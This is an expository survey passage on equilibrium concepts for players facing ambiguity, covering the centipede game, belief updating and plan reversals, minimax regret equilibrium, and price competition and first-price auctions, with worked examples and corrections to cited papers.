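
| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at move 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at move 2 | 1 | 3 |
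| Player 1 stops at move 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Player 2 stops at move 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 4 |

Player 2 prefers 5 to 4 at the last move, so he stops there. Player 1 therefore stops at move 3, player 2 at move 2 and player 1 at move 1. In experiments, players usually continue for a while.

Caution alone does little to change the prediction. In Rothe's perfect Choquet equilibrium, players stop at every move. Continuing looks bad because a rational opponent would stop at the next move and a non-rational one might. Rothe finds this interesting because the conclusion no longer requires players to believe in each other's rationality after a surprising move. The result depends on extreme caution, since his thesis reports an "interior" equilibrium when he limits how averse to uncertainty players can be. The subgame-perfect concept of 2000 also fails to explain the experimental behaviour, which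 James Dow, Werlang and a co-author had explained in 1996 with equilibria that were not subgame perfect.

Lo (1995), in *Extensive Form Games with Uncertainty Averse Players*, derives the standard prediction in a different way. His players have belief sets, and their strategies must remain optimal at every point they think they might reach. He proves that in two-player games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, each of his equilibria contains a Nash equilibrium that makes the same predictions. Player 1 stops at once in every Nash equilibrium of the centipede game, so player 1 also stops at once in Lo's equilibria.

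One of Lo's examples shows why perfect information matters. Player 2 chooses k, m or a safe option r, and player 1 then chooses L or R without knowing whether player 2 chose k or m. For player 2, k is better than r if the probability of L is at least 1/2, and m is better than r if the probability of R is at least 1/2. A Bayesian therefore never chooses r. A maximin player who thinks that the probability of L lies between 0.1 and 0.9 does choose r, because k and m have different worst cases. If player 1 can see player 2's choice, the replies to k and m are separate events. A Bayesian may then expect a bad reply to each and also choose r, in which case an observer cannot distinguish him from the maximin player.

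Eichberger and colleagues predict more cooperation because they allow optimism. They extend Eichberger and Kelsey's equilibrium under ambiguity, in which δ measures a player's doubt and α her pessimism. At move 3, player 1 gets 4 by stopping. If she continues, she expects player 2 to stop and leave her with 3, but she might get 6. Continuing is worth 3 + 3δ(1 − α), so she continues if δ(1 − α) is above 1/3. If she had not expected to reach move 3, she would lose all confidence in her original belief, so her δ would rise to 1 and she would continue if α were below 2/3.

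These two thresholds determine the predictions:

- If δ(1 − α) is above 1/3, both players continue until the last move, where player 2 stops.
- If α is above 2/3, both players stop at every move.
- If both are below these levels, no pure equilibrium exists, because player 1 would stop at a move she expected to reach and continue at one that surprised her.

In an experiment, Kilka and Weber estimated both α and δ at about 1/2, which falls in the last case. Eichberger and colleagues give a mixed equilibrium for that case in which the game ends at one of the last three moves. At the estimated values, player 1 thinks that player 2 is equally likely to stop or continue at the third move from the end, and that she would continue at the next move with probability 1/6.

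They state that this equilibrium exists for all values of δ and α in that range, but it requires a fair amount of doubt. In the four-move game with α at 1/2 and δ at 0.1, player 1 would believe that player 2 continues at move 2 with a probability of only 1/18. Continuing at move 1 would then be worth less than 1.4 to her, so she would stop and take the 2. With α at 1/2, the equilibrium fails whenever δ is below 1/3, and in any equilibrium that replaces it, player 1 sometimes stops at move 1. The model therefore does not show that a very small doubt keeps players cooperating until near the end.

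Pessimism makes players stop here, although it made cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Optimism can also delay agreement in bargaining. In another of Eichberger and colleagues' equilibria, one side first demands everything, the other refuses, and they settle in the second round.

### When a player abandons her own plan

All these concepts need a rule for revising beliefs during the game, and a player who revises her beliefs can drop a plan she had good reason to choose. The following game adapts an urn example of Lo's. Player 2 chooses red, black or yellow. If he chooses yellow, the game ends and player 1 gets 1. Otherwise, player 1 learns only that he did not choose yellow, and she bets on red or black, getting 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. She is sure that red has probability 1/3, but thinks that black could have any probability b from 1/6 to 1/2. Suppose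 that she uses maximin and cannot randomize.

Before play, the plan to bet on red fails only if he chooses black, so it wins with probability at least 1/2. The plan to bet on black fails only if he chooses red, so it wins with probability 2/3, and she prefers it. She then learns that he did not choose yellow and updates each distribution in her set by Bayes' rule. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which lies between 2/5 and 2/3. In the worst case, a bet on red now wins with probability 2/5 and a bet on black with probability 1/3, so she switches to red.

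| Plan | Value before play | Value after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Bet on black | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The payoff from yellow had protected her plan against uncertainty about the probability of black, because black and yellow together have a known probability. She loses this protection once she rules out yellow.

Another updating rule would prevent this reversal but cause a different one. Lo uses maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event its highest probability. Here only b = 1/2 remains, so red has probability 2/5 and black 3/5, and she keeps to her plan. But if yellow pays 0, as in Lo's example, she prefers red before play, when it is worth 1/3 against 1/6 for black, and switches to black after "not yellow". Lo cites a theorem by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton that no updating rule for such preferences avoids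 every reversal.

We can compare the possible responses in the earlier game where yellow pays 1, with Bayesian updating of each distribution. Suppose player 1 can also take a sure payoff of 0.6 at the start instead of playing.

**Commitment.** If she can bind herself to bet on black, she plays, because the plan is worth 2/3. She would pay up to 1/15 to be able to bind herself. Strategic-form concepts in effect give players this ability for free. Eichberger and colleagues argue that if a player can sign a contract or hand the plan to a referee, the modeller should include this as a move in the game.

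Under **consistent planning**, she foresees that she will switch to red. Playing is then worth only 1/2 to her, so she takes the 0.6 and gives up a plan she values more highly. Eichberger and colleagues adopt this approach, which can leave even a game of perfect information without a pure equilibrium. In one of their games, player 1 chooses between two identical branches. Player 2 takes a gamble if she chooses the branch he expected, but becomes so cautious that he plays safe if she chooses the other. Player 1 prefers him to play safe, so she always wants to choose the branch he does not expect. Lo rejects a related approach, which treats a player as a separate agent at each move, because it does not reduce to Nash equilibrium when players maximize expected utility.

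The modeller can avoid reversals by enlarging her belief set until it combines every probability she allows for "not yellow", from 1/2 to 5/6, with every updated probability of red, from 2/5 to 2/3. Decision theorists call such a set rectangular. The plan to bet on black is now worth 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9, while the plan to bet on red is still worth 1/2, so she prefers red from the start and never changes her mind. But the enlarged set allows the probability of red to be anything from 1/5 to 5/9, although she was sure that it was 1/3. Lo's belief sets have a similar structure in two-player games of perfect information, because his players treat an opponent's moves at different points as independent. This is also why ambiguity has no visible effect on their behaviour in those games.

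Eichberger and colleagues mention a theory by Eran Hanany, Klibanoff and Sujoy Mukerji that requires players to update their beliefs in a way that keeps them to their plans. Player 1 would bet on black because of what yellow would have paid her, even though she knows that he did not choose yellow. Options and outcomes that are no longer possible can therefore affect what she does now.

### Regret over time

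Minimax regret has the same problem. In the same game, betting on red gives player 1 a regret of 1 if player 2 chose black, and betting on black gives her a regret of 1 if he chose red. Before play, the highest expected regret is 1/2 for red and 1/3 for black, so she plans to bet on black. After she learns "not yellow" and updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, the highest expected regret is 3/5 for red and 2/3 for black, so she switches to red. The payoff from yellow does not affect her regret, because she receives it under either plan.

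Under minimax regret, unlike maximin, the modeller must also decide whether an option that a player has turned down still counts towards the best payoff she could have had. The modeller's answer can change what the player does next, because minimax regret depends on the menu. Renou and Schlag avoid these questions by defining minimax regret equilibrium for games in strategic form, where players choose once and have nothing to update.

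## Minimax regret equilibrium

Minimax regret equilibrium keeps Klibanoff's condition that a player's belief set must contain the others' actual strategies, but players minimize their maximum regret instead of maximizing their minimum payoff. This brings the predictions closer to Nash equilibrium in some games and moves them further away in others.

### The definition

If player i plays a_i and the others play a_{−i}, her regret is

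r_i(a_i, a_{−i}) = max_b u_i(b, a_{−i}) − u_i(a_i, a_{−i}).

Let R_i(σ_i, π) be the expected value of this regret when she uses the mixed strategy σ_i and the others' actions follow the distribution π. Each player i has a closed, convex belief set Π_i. Renou and Schlag call a profile σ* a minimax regret equilibrium relative to these sets if, for every player i:

1. Π_i contains σ*_{−i}, the distribution that the others' actual strategies generate;
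2. no other mixed strategy gives player i a lower value of max_{π ∈ Π_i} R_i(σ_i, π).

A player's regret is measured against the best reply to the actions the others actually play, not to their mixed strategies. A player in a mixed Nash equilibrium therefore expects some regret, although no other strategy would raise her expected payoff. Renou and Schlag treat actions as the states because the axioms for minimax regret assume that one can change the outcome in one state without changing the outcomes in other states. Mixed strategies do not allow this, since the outcomes against pure actions determine the outcome against every mixture.

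Klibanoff treats the belief sets as part of the equilibrium. Renou and Schlag make the modeller specify them first, because they do not see how the same equilibrium reasoning could lead a player both to expect σ*_{−i} and to hold a wider set of beliefs. But then an equilibrium may not exist. For example, if each player in a prisoner's dilemma is certain that the other will cooperate, both defect, and neither belief set contains what the other does.

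This problem disappears if the belief sets move with the profile. In an ε-minimax regret equilibrium, each player believes that the others follow σ* with probability 1 − ε and may do anything with probability ε. The highest expected regret of a strategy σ_i is then

(1 − ε)R_i(σ_i, σ*_{−i}) + εM_i(σ_i),

where M_i(σ_i) is its highest expected regret against any actions of the others. Condition 1 holds automatically, and a standard fixed-point argument shows that every finite game has such an equilibrium for every ε. At ε = 0 it is a Nash equilibrium, and at ε = 1 each player minimizes regret under complete uncertainty. Acar and Meir (2020), in *Distance-based Equilibria in Normal-Form Games*, build a similar neighbourhood differently. Their players know only that the others' play lies within a certain distance of the actual profile.

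Hyafil and Boutilier (2004), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, used the term "minimax regret equilibrium" earlier, for games in which players cannot assign probabilities to each other's private information.

### The saddle-point theorem

Renou and Schlag find equilibria by giving each player her own Nature, which picks a distribution from Π_i to maximize the player's regret. They prove that σ* satisfies condition 2 exactly when each Π_i contains a belief π*_i such that π*_i maximizes the regret of σ*_i over Π_i, and σ*_i minimizes regret against π*_i over all strategies. The pair (σ*_i, π*_i) is then a saddle point of R_i.

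Suppose first that a saddle point (σ*_i, π*_i) exists. Then the regret of σ*_i over Π_i is highest at π*_i, and any other strategy has at least as much regret there. So σ*_i minimizes the highest regret over Π_i.

For the converse, R_i is linear in both the player's strategy and Nature's distribution, and both choose from compact, convex sets. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives

min_σ max_π R_i(σ, π) = max_π min_σ R_i(σ, π).

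Let σ*_i achieve the left side and π*_i the right side. The regret R_i(σ*_i, π*_i) is at most the highest regret of σ*_i, which is the left side, and at least the lowest regret possible against π*_i, which is the right side. Since the two sides are equal, R_i(σ*_i, π*_i) equals both, so the pair is a saddle point.

Minimizing expected regret against π*_i means maximizing expected payoff against it, as in a single person's game against Nature, so σ*_i is an ordinary best reply to π*_i. The resulting strategy profile need not be a Nash equilibrium, because π*_i can differ from what the other players do.

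### From regret table to equilibrium

Renou and Schlag use this game to show the method:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **b** | 5, 0 | −3, −3 |

It has two pure Nash equilibria, (a, b) and (b, a), and a mixed one in which each player chooses a with probability 3/5. Player 1's best reply to a is b, which pays 5, and her best reply to b is a, which pays 0. Her regrets are therefore:

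| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 3 |

If Player 1 plays a with probability x, her expected regret is 2x when Player 2 plays a and 3(1 − x) when Player 2 plays b. Under complete uncertainty (ε = 1), she minimizes the larger of these by making them equal, which gives x = 3/5 and a regret of 6/5. Player 2 does the same, so the only equilibrium is the mixed Nash equilibrium.

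It is also an equilibrium at every smaller ε. If player 2 plays a with probability 3/5, player 1's expected regret against him is 6/5 whichever action she takes. Only the doubtful part of her belief then affects her choice, and her best choice is again x = 3/5. In Nash equilibrium she is indifferent between all mixtures, but any positive ε makes x = 3/5 strictly best.

At (a, b), player 2 plays b because he expects a. b is his best reply to every belief in his set only if the probability of a is at least 3/5 under each of them, so ε can be at most 2/5. Player 1's choice of a remains a best reply up to ε = 3/5, but the equilibrium fails if either player wants to change. Above ε = 2/5, only the mixed equilibrium remains.

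Both players would get 3 if both chose a, but (a, a) is not a minimax regret equilibrium at any ε. Action a has a regret of 2 if the opponent plays a and 0 if he plays b, so a player who expects her opponent to play a expects the case in which she regrets a most. Maximin players can play (a, a) because they worry about the payoff of −3 from b. A maximin player who expects her opponent to play a is guaranteed 3(1 − ε) from a and 5(1 − ε) − 3ε from b, so she plays a once ε reaches 2/5.

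### The coordination game

In the coordination game, both players get 2 at (U, L), 1 at (D, R) and 0 otherwise. Player 1's regret is 2 if she plays D against L and 1 if she plays U against R. If she plays U with probability x, her expected regret is 2(1 − x) against L and x against R. Under complete uncertainty she chooses x = 2/3, which makes both expected regrets equal to 2/3.

Maximin gave x = 1/3. A maximin player equalizes her payoffs, which takes less weight on U because U has the higher payoff when it succeeds. That higher payoff also means more regret from missing U, so a player who minimizes regret puts more weight on it. Players match with probability 5/9 under either criterion, but those who minimize regret match at (U, L) more often, so their expected payoff is 1 each, compared with 2/3 under maximin.

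In this game, the maximin hedge coincides with the mixed Nash equilibrium, but the regret hedge does not. The opposite holds in the battle of the sexes. Under minimax regret, player 1 again plays U with probability 2/3, and player 2, who prefers to match at (D, R), plays L with probability 1/3. These are also the mixed Nash probabilities. Under maximin, player 1 plays U with probability 1/3 and player 2 plays L with probability 2/3.

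Smaller doubts give a sharper prediction in the coordination game. U and D are equally good for player 1 when L has probability 1/3, so she mixes only if her belief set contains that value. If player 2 plays L with probability 2/3, the lowest probability of L in her belief set is (1 − ε)2/3, so mutual hedging requires ε to be at least 1/2. (D, R) is an equilibrium only up to ε = 1/3, and (U, L) only up to 2/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2, (U, L) is therefore the only ε-minimax regret equilibrium. Under maximin, the mixture with probability 1/3 remains an equilibrium at every ε.

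Minimax regret also passes the payoff-shift test that maximin failed. Adding 1 to player 1's payoff whenever player 2 plays L raises both her best payoff against L and the payoff she receives by 1, so her regret does not change. She still plays U with probability 2/3, whereas a maximin player under complete uncertainty switches to D.

The same cancellation occurs in any game. Adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs against a given combination of the others' actions leaves every regret unchanged, and therefore the set of minimax regret equilibria too. Nash equilibrium has the same property, so with either concept a modeller can ignore outside income that depends only on the others' actions.

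### How close the equilibria are to Nash

Nobody plays a strictly dominated action in a minimax regret equilibrium, because the saddle-point theorem implies that each player best-replies to some belief, and a strictly dominated action is never a best reply. When ε is small enough, players also avoid actions that are eliminated only after repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions, because each player then gives almost all weight to opponents who have already discarded their own dominated actions.

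One can also measure how far a player is from a best reply to what the others really do. Since σ*_i minimizes the highest regret, rearranging that condition shows that her gain from switching to any other strategy σ_i is at most

ε/(1 − ε) × [M_i(σ_i) − M_i(σ*_i)].

A player gives up expected payoff against the others' true strategies only if this lowers her worst regret, and the amount she gives up shrinks to zero as ε does. Every limit of ε-minimax regret equilibria as ε goes to zero is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Renou and Schlag call these limits minimal regret equilibria.

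A strict Nash equilibrium, in which every player would lose by changing strategy, is an ε-minimax regret equilibrium whenever ε is small. Any deviation loses a fixed amount against the expected play, and a small enough doubt about that play cannot outweigh the loss. A game can therefore have several such equilibria at once, as with (U, L) and (D, R) when ε is below 1/3. Yang and Pu (2012), in *Existence and stability of minimax regret equilibria*, prove that most problems, in a topological sense, have a single minimax regret equilibrium. This result cannot hold for the ε version when ε is small, because (U, L) and (D, R) would both remain equilibria after slight changes in the payoffs.

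Weakly dominated strategies can survive as well. (One strategy weakly dominates another if it never pays less and sometimes pays more.) Renou and Schlag's example treats both players alike, so player 1's payoffs describe the whole game:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **b** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **c** | 6 | 0 | 1 |

For player 1, c weakly dominates b, because its payoff is 1 higher against c and the same otherwise. Yet both players choosing a and b with probability 1/2 each is an ε-minimax regret equilibrium for every ε. This mixture has an expected regret of 3 against a, 3 against b and 1 against c. Moving probability from b to c would lower only the regret against c, leaving the highest regret at 3.

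Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014) show in *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization* how to remove such strategies under complete uncertainty. Deleting a player's weakly dominated strategies does not change the regret of that player's remaining strategies, so deleting them before or after minimizing regret gives the same answer. In this game, the answer is to play a and c with probability 1/2 each. This is not an equilibrium for small ε, because against that mixture c gives a payoff of 3.5 and a gives 0.

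Renou and Schlag do not regard the survival of weakly dominated strategies as a defect. The usual argument against such strategies is that a careful player should allow for every mistake an opponent might make. A player who minimizes regret instead guards against the mistake that would cause her the most regret, and Renou and Schlag see no clear reason to prefer one kind of caution to the other. Minimizing regret can also exclude equilibria that other refinements keep. In another of their games, b always gives a payoff of 0, while a gives 1 against a, 0 against b and −1 against a strictly dominated third action. The equilibrium (b, b) is perfect in Selten's sense, because b is best if opponents are more likely to play the third action by mistake than to play a. But a player who minimizes regret also considers the payoff of 1 she would miss by not playing a if her opponent did, so she plays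 a at least half the time, however small ε is.

### When the opponent may not be rational

Minimax regret players do not have to assume that their opponents are rational, so they can choose actions that are not rationalizable. Renou and Schlag give this example:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 4, 2 | 4, 5 |
| **b** | 2, 0 | 5, 1 |

For player 2, b strictly dominates a. Player 1's best reply to b is b, so (b, b) is the only rationalizable outcome. Her regret from b is 2 if player 2 plays a, and her regret from a is 1 if he plays b. Since a becomes her best reply once he plays a with probability 1/3, she plays b when ε is below 1/3. Above this threshold, she plays a with probability 2/3. Maximin has the same threshold, but above it she plays a for certain because a guarantees her 4.

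Player 2 always plays b, so an observer will often see (a, b), which has both the highest total payoff and the smallest difference between the players. An experimenter might attribute this to a concern for fairness when player 1 is only being cautious. But to be this cautious, player 1 must take seriously a one-in-three chance that player 2 will do something that is certain to lower his own payoff by at least 1.

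Much less doubt is enough in an example from Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 loses 1 for certain by playing a. If player 2 is sure she won't play a, he plays y. But y has a regret of 100 against a, while x has a regret of only 1 against b. Once ε exceeds 1/101, he plays x with probability 100/101, so he almost always forgoes the extra 1 that y would earn him against b.

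These two games do not show that minimax regret is especially vulnerable to the objection that an action no rational opponent would take should not determine anyone's choice. A Bayesian who assigned a probability above 1/101 to player 1 playing a would also choose x. Maximin players react similarly to the payoff of −100 in Klibanoff's game, where player 2 chooses the safe action with probability 51/53 under maximin and 52/53 under minimax regret.

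A version of matching pennies isolates what is peculiar to regret:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b | Player 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 4, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, −2 |

For player 2, both a and b strictly dominate c. Without c the game is zero-sum, and maximin, minimax regret and Nash equilibrium all give a and b probability 1/2 each. Maximin and Nash equilibrium still do when c is included. Player 1 benefits if player 2 plays c, so c never affects her worst case.

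But if he plays c and she plays b, she misses a gain of 4. Suppose player 2 mixes a and b equally, so her expected regret against him is 1 whatever she does. If she also mixes equally, her expected regret against c is 2, and her highest regret is (1 − ε) + 2ε = 1 + ε. (Renou and Schlag's working paper prints 1 + 3ε.) She can lower it to 1 + ε/3 by playing a with probability 2/3, which makes her expected regret 4/3 against both a and c.

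Renou and Schlag conclude that for every positive ε, the only equilibrium has player 1 playing a with probability 2/3 and player 2 mixing equally. This is correct only when ε is at least 1/4. With less doubt, player 2 would exploit player 1's preference for a by playing a more often, since he wins when they match. The claim also contradicts their own result on limits, because these strategies do not approach a Nash equilibrium as ε vanishes. When ε is below 1/4, player 1 plays a with probability 1/(2(1 − ε)) and player 2 with probability (1 + ε)/(2(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.01, these probabilities are 50.5 and 51 per cent.

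The dominated column affects play, but a small doubt changes play only slightly. In Halpern and Pass's game, however, a doubt of 1 per cent reverses the prediction because the possible loss is a hundred times the gain. Both results depend on assigning all of ε to the action that maximizes the other player's regret, however bad that action is for the player who takes it. A player who makes a mistake might choose a different action.

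The general definition does not require this assumption. A modeller who thinks that player 2 is certainly rational can leave c out of player 1's belief set, which reduces the game to ordinary matching pennies. Renou and Schlag say that adapting Lo's stricter condition on beliefs to regret would be straightforward, but they choose not to because most subjects in experiments seem unsure whether others are rational. That is a good reason to allow some doubt about whether an opponent will avoid dominated actions, but not to give the opponent's worst mistake the same weight as a trivial one.

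### Doubts about several opponents

With three or more players, ε can mean two different things. A player may think that with probability ε her whole theory of the others is wrong, in which case they may do anything together. Or she may doubt each opponent separately, so that two unexpected actions occur together with a probability of at most ε². Renou and Schlag compare the two in a game where players 2 and 3 each have a strictly dominant action a. Player 1's payoffs depend on what they do:

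| | Both play a | Only one plays a | Both play b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **b** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Players 2 and 3 play a in every Nash equilibrium, and player 1 may then mix in any proportion. If she is uncertain about both opponents jointly, Nature can make them both play b when she plays a, or make only one of them play b when she plays b. Each action has a maximum regret of ε, so she minimizes her maximum regret by mixing equally. This is the only equilibrium for any positive ε.

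If she doubts them separately, her regret from a is at most ε², because it arises only when both deviate. When Nature makes each of them as likely as possible to play b, her regret from b is 2ε(1 − ε), the probability that exactly one of them plays b. She prefers to play a with certainty as long as ε² is no more than 2ε(1 − ε), which means ε is at most 2/3. At ε = 0.1, the highest probability that both deviate is 10 per cent with joint doubt and 1 per cent with separate doubts.

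Each version selects a different equilibrium from a continuum. Joint doubt is appropriate for a player like Klibanoff's, who knows that her opponents share a norm but not what it is, while separate doubts are appropriate when opponents make unrelated mistakes.

### Designing games for doubtful players

A planner may want an outcome to depend on people's preferences without knowing what those preferences are. The planner can design a game for them to play. The game implements the planner's rule if, whatever the preferences, its equilibria lead to exactly the outcomes that the rule allows. Eric Maskin showed that with at least three people, two conditions are enough to make this possible in Nash equilibrium:

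- Maskin monotonicity: if the rule allows an outcome, and preferences then change without making that outcome fall below any alternative it previously matched or beat for anyone, the rule still allows it.
- No veto power: if everyone except perhaps one person ranks an outcome first, the rule allows it.

Renou and Schlag (2011), in *Implementation in minimax regret equilibrium*, prove that rules with these two properties are also implementable in ε-minimax regret equilibrium for every ε in [0, 1). The planner can therefore still implement all of these rules when participants doubt one another's rationality.

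## Price competition and bidding under the rival concepts

Price competition is a good test of these concepts because their predictions for it differ sharply. Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. A buyer wants one unit, will pay up to 1 for it, and buys from whichever firm charges less. If the prices are equal, each firm makes the sale with probability 1/2. Economists call this kind of game Bertrand competition.

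The only Nash equilibrium is for both firms to charge 0, so competition between just two firms eliminates all profit. If both prices are positive, a firm that loses or shares the sale would do better to undercut its rival slightly. If only one price is 0, the firm charging it could raise its price a little and still win. Randomizing does not create another equilibrium, because a firm charging the highest price that either of them uses would lose or share the sale, and would do better to undercut.

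### Why regret produces a spread of prices

If the rival charges q, a firm does best by undercutting slightly, which earns it just under q. Renou and Schlag point out that a firm can regret its price p for two reasons. If p is below q, it made the sale but could have charged more, so its regret is q − p. If p is above q, it lost a sale worth q, so its regret is q.

The Nash outcome, in which both firms charge 0, is not an ε-minimax regret equilibrium for any positive ε. Suppose a firm expects its rival to charge 0 but doubts this to degree ε. If the rival does charge 0, the firm could not have earned anything, so it has no regret at any price. Its expected regret therefore comes only from the doubtful part of its belief. If the firm charges 0, its highest expected regret is ε, which occurs if the rival charges 1. If it charges 1/2, its highest expected regret is only ε/2.

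To find the equilibrium, Renou and Schlag guess that the firm's Nature maximizes its regret by charging the monopoly price of 1. Let G(p) be the probability that the actual rival charges p or less. At a price p below 1, the firm then expects to earn

p[(1 − ε)(1 − G(p)) + ε].

As p approaches 1, the firm sells only when Nature has replaced the rival, so it earns ε. A firm that randomizes must expect the same profit from every price it uses. Setting the expression equal to ε gives

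G(p) = (1 − ε/p)/(1 − ε), for p between ε and 1.

A price below ε would earn less than ε even if it always won, so no firm charges one.

It remains to check the guess about Nature. When the rival charges q, the firm's expected regret is q minus its expected profit:

q − ε ln(q/ε)/(1 − ε).

This is convex in q, so it is highest at one end of the range. It equals ε at q = ε and 1 + ε ln ε/(1 − ε) at q = 1. The value at q = 1 is higher when ε is below about 0.394. Above that bound, Nature does better by charging ε, which makes the firm lose every sale, so the formula for G no longer gives an equilibrium.

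The average price is −ε ln ε/(1 − ε). When ε is 0.1, this is 0.256, and the buyer, who takes the lower of the two prices, pays about 0.165 on average. Identical firms therefore charge different prices and make a profit. Renou and Schlag consider this a close match to the experimental and field data collected by Michael Baye and John Morgan.

Even a small doubt raises prices disproportionately. A firm can always charge just under 1 and hope that its rival does something strange, which earns it almost ε, so it has no reason to charge less than ε. Most prices are well above this minimum. The average price is 2.6 times ε when ε is 10 per cent, 4.7 times when it is 1 per cent and 6.9 times when it is 0.1 per cent. This ratio grows without limit as ε approaches 0, so the slope of the average price is infinite there. Renou and Schlag call the increase "dramatic", but a 1 per cent doubt still raises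 the average price only to 0.047, less than a twentieth of the monopoly price.

### More firms

With n firms, the result depends on whether a firm doubts each rival separately or all of them together. If the doubts are separate, a firm charging just under 1 makes the sale only if all n − 1 rivals depart from their expected strategies, which has probability ε^(n−1). Prices can then fall as low as ε^(n−1), and the distribution becomes

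G(p) = (1 − εp^(−1/(n−1)))/(1 − ε).

For small ε, the average price is now only about ε/(n − 2), so its slope at ε = 0 is finite and approaches 0 as the number of firms grows.

If the doubt is joint, all the rivals may depart from their strategies at once with probability ε, however many there are. Nature must then spread its price over a range. If it always charged 1, firms would crowd their prices just below 1, and Nature could cause more regret by undercutting them.

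For five firms and ε = 0.1, Renou and Schlag's working paper gives a distribution that starts at 0.1 and has a kink at 0.59. This is not an equilibrium. Under their distribution, a price of 0.7 earns at most 0.08 under any belief in the firm's set, while a price just below 0.1 earns at least about 0.09. Solving the same conditions again gives prices from 0.079 to 1, with a kink at 0.73. Their conclusion that joint doubt leads to much higher prices still holds:

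| ε = 0.1 | Average price charged | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 0.256 | 0.165 |
| Five firms, separate doubts | 0.037 | 0.0003 |
| Five firms, joint doubt | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Three extra competitors almost eliminate profit when the firms have separate doubts, but the buyer gains nothing from them when the doubt is joint. Predicting the effect of a new competitor therefore requires knowing which kind of doubt the firms have.

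Firms with different costs also randomize their prices. If one of two firms has no costs, the other has a cost of 0.5, and ε is 0.1, the low-cost firm charges between 0.53 and 0.76 and the high-cost firm charges between 0.53 and 1. As ε shrinks to zero, the low-cost firm's price approaches its rival's cost of 0.5.

### Why maximin changes nothing

For a maximin firm, the worst case is a rival that charges 0, since the firm then earns nothing at any price. Under ε-contamination, a price therefore guarantees 1 − ε times its expected profit against the rival's actual strategy. This factor is the same for every price, so the firm's best replies are the same as in the ordinary game. A price of 0 is still the only equilibrium for every ε below 1.

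This equilibrium is not unique at ε = 1, although Renou and Schlag state that it is unique for every ε. At that value, every price guarantees exactly 0, so every price is optimal under maximin.

Minimax regret still gives a solution at ε = 1. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2025), in *Prior-Independent Bidding Strategies for First-Price Auctions*, solve a bidding problem of the same mathematical form. Their solution implies that each firm should draw its price from the distribution G(p) = 1 + ln p, between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1. The firm's expected regret is 1/e against every rival price in that range and lower against any rival price below 1/e. The average price is about 0.63.

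Optimism also raises prices. In Eichberger and Kelsey's equilibrium under ambiguity, an optimist gives extra weight to the best case, in which the rival charges more and the firm makes the sale. A firm with doubt δ and no pessimism values the price p at p[(1 − δ)(1 − G(p)) + δ]. This is the expression for the regret-minimizing firm's profit, with δ in place of ε. Optimistic firms therefore choose prices from the same distribution, so an economist could not tell from prices alone whether firms were optimistic or minimizing regret.

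### Pessimism when the worst case depends on the action

Caution has no effect in the basic game because the worst case is equally bad at every price. In *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2008) study two markets where this is not so.

In their Bertrand model the products are similar but not identical, so a firm keeps some customers even if its rival is cheaper. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, firm 1 sells a + bp₂ − cp₁ units, each of which costs k to make. Its worst case is a rival price of k. A pure pessimist with doubt δ therefore chooses p₁ as if the rival's price were (1 − δ)p₂ + δk. In the symmetric equilibrium, both firms charge

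(a + ck + δbk)/(2c − (1 − δ)b).

With a = 4, b = 1, c = 2 and k = 1, this price is 2 in Nash equilibrium and falls to 1.86 when δ is 0.5.

Cournot competition works differently, because firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. In Eichberger and colleagues' example, the price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs c. Firm 1's worst case is that its rival floods the market and drives the price to 0. If the rival is expected to produce y, a pure pessimist values an output of x at

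(1 − δ)x(1 − x − y) − cx.

Doubt lowers a firm's expected revenue but not its cost, so the firm produces less. With c = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, each firm's output falls from 0.267 in Nash equilibrium to 0.25, the price rises from 0.467 to 0.5, and both firms make more profit.

Pessimism lowers Bertrand prices and raises Cournot prices, although a pessimistic firm in either market fears that its rival will compete hard. Prices are usually strategic complements, so a firm that expects its rival to set a low price does best to lower its own. Quantities are usually strategic substitutes, so the best response to a large output is to produce less. Eichberger and colleagues suggest that pessimism could explain why firms sometimes produce less than the Nash quantity without any sign of collusion.

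The Cournot result also depends on how much rival output the firm fears. If production costs nothing, a firm that fears a flooded market would earn 0 there whatever it produces, so pessimism has no effect, as in the basic pricing game. If the firm fears a large rival output that still leaves the price above 0, pessimism reduces its own output even when production costs nothing.

In both Cournot and Bertrand markets, an owner can gain by hiring a manager who is more optimistic than the owner. In a Cournot market, an optimistic manager expects the rival to produce little and so produces more, which leads the rival to cut back. In a Bertrand market, the manager sets a higher price, and the rival raises its price too. This works only if the rival anticipates how the manager will behave.

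### From prices to bids

The pricing game is also a first-price auction in reverse. In a sealed-bid first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose two bidders both value an object at 1. A bidder who wins with a bid of b gains 1 − b, which is what a firm earns by making a sale at that price. Replacing p with 1 − b turns the price distribution into

Ĝ(b) = εb/((1 − ε)(1 − b)), for b between 0 and 1 − ε.

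In Nash equilibrium, both bidders bid 1 and the seller takes the whole value. When ε is 0.1, they bid 0.744 on average, and the seller receives about 0.835.

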